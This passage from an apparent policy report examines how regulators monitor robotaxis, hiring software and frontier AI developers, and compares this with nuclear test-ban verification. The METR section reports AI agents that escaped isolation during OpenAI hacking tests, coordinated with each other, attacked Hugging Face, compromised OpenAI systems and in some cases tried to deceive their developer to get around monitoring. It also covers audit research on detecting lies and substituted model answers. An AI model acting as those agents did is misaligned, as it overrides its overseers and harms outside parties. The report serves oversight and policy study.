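|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Test with a trained person ready to take over | Insurance or a bond, and driver training |
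| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Offer the cars to the public | 50,000 miles of driverless testing and a safety case |
| Passenger service | Public Utilities Commission | Carry passengers, and charge fares once it has a deployment permit | A passenger safety plan |

The mileage figures come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced a revision of the rules in April. The figures apply to light vehicles, while heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each phase. Inside Global Tech explains that the revision did not change the commission's separate requirements for robotaxis.

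Fifty thousand miles is enough to expose a car that constantly makes mistakes, but not to show that a car is safer than a human driver. Human drivers have about 4 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), or an average of 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car could therefore easily complete the test without a crash even if its crash rate were higher than theirs.

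The safety case has to fill this gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The company describes the case and how the evidence supports it, but doesn't submit all the evidence, which the California DMV expected to be "highly technical and voluminous" (*Final Statement of Reasons*). The department can ask for more of the evidence and consult outside experts. Its approval still depends on its assessment of the company's argument, and it verifies much less than the length of the application might suggest.

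### What companies report

Testing before release proves little, so what the state learns afterwards matters a lot. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning each time a test car left autonomous mode. The DMV dropped this requirement in 2026 because the count included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. A company that told its test drivers to take over early would have looked less safe than one that was reckless.

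Companies now send data monthly or quarterly on mileage, crashes, hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck. For cars with test drivers, they also report malfunctions that force the driver to take over.

| Record | Who produces it | How the state could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The company | Police reports, insurance claims, injured people, other agencies |
| Miles driven | The company | Odometers and trip records, if the company provides them |
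| Hard braking | The company | The car's own data, and little else |
| Stuck cars | The company | Complaints from motorists, firefighters and bus operators |
| Traffic violations | The police | Officers' notices, which do not depend on the company |

Police previously could not ticket a driverless car in the ordinary way, because there was no driver to cite. Under the 2026 rules, they can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for a moving violation. The DMV can also demand information about a particular incident.

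California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each car to carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and retrievable with a commercially available tool, and the company must preserve it for three years. This form of model-side logging is good for establishing why a car hit something, but would be less useful for establishing what the car did next.

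### Cruise in October 2023

The Cruise case centered on what a robotaxi did after it hit a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

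Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. It heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not describe it, relying on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive them.

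On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

The later penalties were all for Cruise's reporting, not the car's driving. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the milder account in the law firm's report.

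The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024, also citing cost and competition. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) presents the case as a warning of how quickly a safety incident can derail a business in the industry.

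The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permits for the crash alone, because the software had moved a car with a person trapped underneath. But if Cruise had reported the crash honestly, officials could have discussed a repair with a company they believed. Once they doubted its account of one crash, they had reason to doubt its other reports, which supplied most of what they knew about its cars. Under the 2026 rules, misrepresenting safety information is still a ground for immediate suspension.

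### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, with corrective measures in place.

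The measures did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The DMV concluded that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covered both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), but Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

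City service continued. The DMV could treat city service separately because its permits already divide driving into parts. A company applies to operate in an "operational design domain", the set of conditions its cars can handle, such as areas, road types, speeds and weather. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes its approved conditions by roadway type, among other things. To add a new roadway type, a company must amend its permit and, for an ordinary car, test for at least 25,000 more miles.

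The DMV also knew where each incident had happened, and the known construction incursions were on freeways. Since April it has had explicit power to remove a road type from a permit, reduce the size of a fleet, limit its hours or require a person in the car. Its formal options in 2023 were cruder, although it had persuaded Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet a few weeks before one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

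Some of the problems that driverless cars have on freeways can also arise on city streets. Cities have construction zones, and a car that misreads cones on a freeway may misread them on a side street. Within days of the order becoming public, Waymo issued two federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for manual traffic control (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). In the second, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which are at least as common in cities as on freeways. Both recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

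California's rules allow the DMV to immediately suspend vehicles whose driving software is under an open recall, so it could probably have stopped the whole fleet, but it does not appear to have done so. The department may have tolerated the same fault in a city because speeds are lower there, but its public statements were only about freeways.

To return to the freeways, Waymo has to submit data showing that it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but has set no date. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, so California's finding also protected road workers outside the state.

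### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo answered the ban partly with its crash record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Waymo said the 82 percent reduction amounted to 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

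The 1,026 is an estimate, and the comparison depends on it. Waymo's researchers published their method in 2025 with an earlier set of data. They counted crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of fault, and divided by the miles driven. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same places, giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate to account for crashes that people do not report to the police. Federal researchers estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported.

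This correction is reasonable, since a robotaxi company has to report minor injuries that two motorists might settle between themselves. If the 2026 figure uses the same correction, removing it would reduce the 82 percent to about 74 percent, but Waymo would still be much safer than the human average.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes. It covered roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, TechSpot reports. This percentage and Waymo's own measure different kinds of crash over different periods, so the gap between them is not a sign that Waymo exaggerated. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, pointing out that crash data on autonomous vehicles is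 much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Outside researchers probably also have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven in the past may be weak evidence about the current cars. There is strong evidence that Waymo reduces injuries, but the evidence on deaths is still limited. RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was below the human one. Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in 2025 when a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles.

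Waymo's crash record is consistent with the freeway order. The cars that drove into the closure on Route 101 hit nobody, so they added miles but no crashes to the record. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would have had to wait until a car hit a road worker before acting. Most of the 270 million miles were also probably on city streets, because public freeway rides had run for only about six months before the May pause.

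### Why this use could be monitored

Driverless cars are unusually easy to monitor. They operate in public, where people can film them, as a motorist did during the encounter with the Highway Patrol. Crashes leave damage, injuries and insurance claims. Only a few companies operate the cars, and each can recall or halt its fleet from a central office. None could keep operating secretly for long after losing its permit. The DMV can therefore permit the cars in stages, as Utah planned to do with prescription renewals, and withdraw part of the permission when something goes wrong.

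Regulators can still miss some of what happens on public roads. Many people knew that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but regulators needed the full footage and an honest account to understand what happened after the impact. Near misses are also harder to find than crashes, unless someone films them.

The 2026 rules provide some direct evidence that monitoring can replace stricter conditions. The DMV had proposed making manufacturers list every route their vehicles would use. It dropped the idea after companies complained of the burden, and explained that safety cases, regular data and its new power to demand incident information would help it oversee them instead. The same rules ended California's ban on autonomous trucks of 10,001 pounds or more. Better reporting may have made officials more comfortable with that decision, but trucks had never been harder to monitor than cars, and officials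 also wanted to open the state to driverless freight.

Arizona counts against the claim that weak monitoring produces bans. In 2018 it let companies run driverless cars largely on their written assurance that the cars would obey traffic law, and it required much less reporting than California did. Its governor wanted to attract the industry. California's legislature had also opened the way for driverless cars in 2012, years before the DMV had most of its current tools. Monitoring seems to better explain how California could keep permitting the cars after Cruise, and restrict Waymo without stopping it, than why either state first allowed them.

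## Hiring algorithms, frontier developers and third-party audits

Motorists and road crews can see a driverless car enter a closed lane, but a job applicant screened out by hiring software usually sees only a rejection email and may not know that the employer used software. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use such software to hire a third-party auditor, who can examine records that neither applicants nor the city see. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire third-party auditors from 2028.

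### How a bias audit works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The law covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An employer may use such software only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

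The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the software advances, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The city's rules require this calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |
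| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

In this invented example, an auditor who compared only men with women, or only white with Black applicants, would find a selection rate of 40 percent for each group and an impact ratio of 1.00. The disparity appears only when applicants are grouped by both sex and race.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer whose software has a ratio of 0.6 complies with the city's law once it publishes the figure. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

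The ratio is also unreliable without a lot of data. Suppose the software advances 40 percent of men and 40 percent of women in the long run. With ten applicants of each sex, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about two-thirds of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would almost never do so.

### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5 percent. Only 13 had posted the required notice to candidates.

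The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, software is a decision tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that its software falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them.

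ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that, according to lawyers, companies had used this freedom. One lawyer said that several clients put their audits aside after the city narrowed the definition in April 2023, on the grounds that humans were still involved enough in their decisions. Some of them may be right, but the definition is easy to exploit. A recruiter might receive 2,000 applications, let software rank them and read only the top 50 carefully. The recruiter could sincerely say that human judgement decided who got the job, although no human had considered the other 1,950 people.

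Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some other employers went further than the law required and stopped using the software, even though the city had taken no enforcement action and only about 25 companies had filed audits. The audit condition therefore worked somewhat like a ban for cautious employers but had almost no effect on those willing to interpret the definition in their own favor.

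### The comptroller's review of the city

New York's state comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

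The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how the companies had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the department had found about 6 percent of the violations.

Regulators' detection rates are rarely measured, even roughly. This measurement is flawed because the 17 are only potential violations and one company may account for several. Most are also faults in audits, which are weak evidence of how often the software discriminates. But all 32 companies had at least published something, and the department was probably worse at finding employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

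The department blamed its limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. Without these steps, the department seems unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance if it exists. Limited resources were also not the only problem, since according to DLA Piper the department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither.

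New York City kept permitting hiring software under a condition it barely enforced. Weak monitoring did not lead it to a ban.

### What the frontier laws let outsiders examine

Frontier developers are companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on them that use similar definitions. Illinois defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

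| Law | What developers report about themselves | Who must or may check independently |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days | Nobody has to |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents, and critical incidents within 72 hours | Nobody has to |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar documents, and critical incidents within 72 hours | An auditor, every year from 2028 |
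| The EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents | The AI Office, or experts it appoints, if it chooses |

California and New York rely on self-reporting. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, developers in California publish frameworks and transparency reports, and the state has a channel for reporting critical incidents. Outsiders can see whether a company has published these documents and whether they contradict one another, but they mostly depend on employees to reveal whether the documents match what the company did. The law protects employees who speak up.

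The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, including the right to test models itself, but its small staff has to decide when to use them. No developer faces a routine annual inspection.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Cooley, describes the law's audit as a move from transparency to verification. That is broadly right, but the law's text is narrower than the guide suggests.

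Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act does not mention a right to query the model. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

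The developer also writes the framework it must follow. If the framework requires the developer to test before each release whether the model can help with biological weapons, an auditor can verify that staff ran the tests, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge their quality. Cooley expects auditors to evaluate the safety of models and the effectiveness of safeguards. An ambitious auditor might do so, but a developer could reasonably reply that the law requires only a compliance check. The duty to report incidents is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

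The Act does not clearly entitle regulators to see everything the auditor wrote. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". Another provision keeps any unredacted reports they hold out of public records, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

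Illinois had banned AI therapy only a year earlier. The audit law passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists Bob Morgan, a sponsor of the therapy ban, among its co-sponsors. The audit law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Frontier models would have been a stronger candidate for a ban than therapy chatbots if Illinois legislators banned whatever they could not monitor. They required monitoring instead, probably in part because far more people and businesses in Illinois use frontier models. The law also reserves AI regulation to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, so Chicago presumably cannot copy New York City's hiring law.

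### The terms of METR's investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually well-documented outside investigation of a frontier developer. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers to investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

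METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what the two sides agreed. The researchers would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

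OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI planned to prevent a repeat. It also excluded anything after 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date. METR could explain much of what had happened, but a regulator deciding whether OpenAI should resume such tests would have needed answers to the excluded questions.

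About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it meant that METR, which could read what the agents had done, could not rerun the test with different instructions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it trained and used the research model. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to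 rely on METR's assurance about this, which is better than having to rely on OpenAI's.

For its first two visits, METR had about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR revised its report substantially as a result. To check the new set, the researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in their records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

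Three people could not read over a thousand very long records in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. About 5 percent of the attackers were copies of the same model. METR found that its AI assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

California's law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Under Illinois's definition, OpenAI could probably also have concluded that it did not have to report. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which some of these agents attempted, but only if this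 shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have. OpenAI gave METR more data than it had first agreed to, but it could have refused. A regulator that permits AI uses cannot rely on investigations that companies are free to decline.

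### How much access an audit needs

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because they worry about exposing trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or more computing power.

They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. In each experiment they varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many of the model's answers it had, and how large the probe was. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the output and then the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to an answer.

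The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which is close to what New York City's auditors do. The second was to detect when a developer answered an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. For the last two tasks, the researchers scored each probe by how reliably it ranked a dishonest answer above an honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

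| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a gap between groups | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points, if the probe is large enough |
| Detect substituted answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | No help with outputs alone; otherwise little beyond 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | The first visible hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

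A fairness auditor can therefore use data instead of access to the model. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs gains little from seeing inside the model. A company that sells hiring software could give an auditor thousands of past decisions and keep its model secret without making the estimate much less accurate.

For lie detection, more data only partly made up for missing hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, the average score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that a probe reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. On one of the four models, Mistral, more data did make up for the missing layers.

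A probe that had access only to final outputs detected substituted answers no better than chance, however many answers it was given. This matters for fairness audits too, because a cheap audit that checks only outputs works only if those outputs come from the software in use. An auditor could avoid this problem by sending test applications through the live product without telling the company.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made them slightly worse on these lies. An auditor who tested a detector on the kinds of lies it was trained on could be badly overconfident about a model in ordinary use.

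These results are early, and the first two tasks used tiny artificial models with five inputs. The charts show the best of 64 attempts for each combination of resources, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse. The finding that different audits need different kinds of access seems reliable, but the exact trade-offs between data and access probably do not apply to other models.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

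In New York City and Illinois, the company under audit hires the auditor. Illinois bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. (The rule on chip exports to China similarly bars testing laboratories from having a financial stake in the sale.) These protections are useful, but auditors know that a developer that dislikes this year's auditor can still choose another next year. Illinois also requires the auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, though its Act does not clearly exclude someone who owns shares in the developer.

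The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

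A state could copy this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself. A bill in Congress would go part of the way. The July version, described in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would have the Commerce Department license and oversee independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to hire one to assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. This assessment would be broader than the Illinois audit, and an auditor could lose its licence for doing it badly. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress has not passed it.

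METR avoided the problem of fees by refusing payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that it still relies on good relationships with companies, and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite it back.

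Auditors are also scarce. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the technology trade association CCIA argued that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet. CCIA has an interest in delay, but academics who favour outside checks describe a similar gap. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that the training and accreditation of AI auditors are only beginning. Their method examines both how an organisation builds a system and what the system does, and they tried it on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance. By contrast, New York City's audits look only at results, and Illinois's will look mostly at process.

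Few developers are large enough for the Illinois law to apply, so a handful of competent auditing firms would be enough. It may be hard to staff even those with people who understand frontier models but have no ties to the companies that build them.

### What an audit would have to establish

If Illinois replaced its ban on AI therapy with permission for audited chatbots, the audit would have to measure the harm the ban is meant to prevent, such as dangerous advice to someone in crisis. Checking whether a company had followed its own framework would not be enough, because a company could pass by promising little. The regulator would have to write the test or at least approve it.

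The test would also have to be large, since a small sample can miss rare harms, as Utah's reviews of prescription renewals could. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, an auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, and these would have to resemble conversations with real patients. Simulating patients with software makes a test of this size practical, but the software may not ramble or leave things out as people do. This approach doesn't work for a catastrophe that might happen only once, so a regulator has to judge the safeguards against it directly.

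The regulator would need to know how often the auditor misses a problem, and it could find out by planting problems for the auditor to find. The comptroller used test calls to check New York City's complaints line in this way. In a similar exercise with an AI model, cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A state could give would-be auditors a chatbot with known faults and license those who found most of the faults.

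Their scores would give the regulator a rough detection rate to weigh against the possible harm. In the earlier hypothetical example, monitoring had to stop about 42 percent of harmful uses, but 96.5 percent when each one did far more damage. An auditor who finds half the planted faults might therefore be good enough for a scheduling assistant but not for a chatbot that talks to suicidal patients. The detection rate could be lower in a real product, where faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

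The audit also has to describe the version people are using. A developer that changes its chatbot every month would have to report significant changes and submit to new tests between annual audits. The regulator could check for unreported changes by using the product through ordinary accounts.

Permission would then have to end if the chatbot failed its audit or the audit expired. The Illinois frontier law does not make permission depend on an audit. A developer that received a damning audit would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days and might face a fine, but the audit provisions would not require it to withdraw the model.

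## Compute reporting and international limits on AI training

Illinois can require a developer by law to admit an auditor, but no authority can require the United States and China to admit one. A limit on AI training that covered both countries would last only if each agreed to it and could tell whether the other was complying. Nuclear powers spent decades on the same problem. When they could not verify a ban on underground tests, they left the tests legal, whereas the descriptive claim predicts that they would have banned them.

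### The test bans of 1963 and 1974

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1955 and took eight years, mainly because the two sides disagreed about how to check compliance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from an explosion in the air, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so someone may have to visit the site to tell which it was.

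In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships, with inspections of suspicious events. New data from American nuclear tests then showed that the experts' methods for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had thought. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States insisted on at least seven.

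According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States and Britain proposed two treaties in August 1962. One would have banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, while the other would have allowed underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union at first rejected the second proposal, but Premier Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in July 1963, and negotiators finished the treaty within ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, where both sides thought they could already detect violations.

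Weak monitoring did widen the ban in one respect. The treaty also prohibits peaceful nuclear explosions in those places because, as acting secretary of state George Ball explained to President Kennedy, they were difficult to tell from weapons tests without additional controls. The parties could detect explosions in the air but could not determine their purpose, so they banned them all. They left underground explosions legal unless the debris crossed a border, because they could not reliably detect small ones. Both decisions fit Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that a ban suits activities that inspectors can easily see.

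Verification was one obstacle to a full ban on nuclear tests, and both superpowers' desire for new weapons was another. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, points out that the 1963 treaty helped them develop those weapons by making underground tests routine. Governments that badly wanted a full ban could probably have agreed on between three and seven on-site inspections a year. The United States signed a treaty against all tests in 1996 but has never ratified it, even though seismic monitoring has improved greatly since 1963.

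In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified the treaty for years, though each announced in 1976 that it would respect the limit. Talks on stronger verification began in 1987, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new verification terms, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. These allowed on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and measurement of the shock wave close to the explosion for any above 50. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits joint experiments for this progress, in which each country's experts assessed the other's measuring methods. Better relations between Washington and Moscow also made the experiments and the ratification easier.

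The parties agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody can predict an explosion's yield exactly. A limit on AI training would need a similar allowance, since estimates of training compute are also imprecise.

### Why a state may refuse a ban it cannot check

A state that signs a treaty gives something up itself, and if its rival cheats, it may end up worse off than if it had never signed. A domestic regulator usually doesn't face this risk when it bans something, because it isn't competing with the people it regulates. If a toy maker secretly breaks California's ban on chatbot toys, some children face harm, though fewer than would have without the law. California can send police or sue, and it has not put itself at a disadvantage by passing the ban.

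Suppose a government assigns a value of 3 to both sides stopping the training of larger models, 1 to both continuing, and −5 to stopping while its rival secretly continues. If it thinks the rival will cheat with probability p, stopping has an expected value of 3 − 8p, which is less than 1 when p is above 25 percent. The government will then continue, even if both governments would prefer to stop together. Monitoring can make an agreement possible by lowering p, because a rival that expects inspectors to catch it is less likely to cheat.

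*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument without the numbers, and adds that one-sided restraint may do little to reduce the danger because the rival can still build the system that everyone fears. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes Vice President J. D. Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

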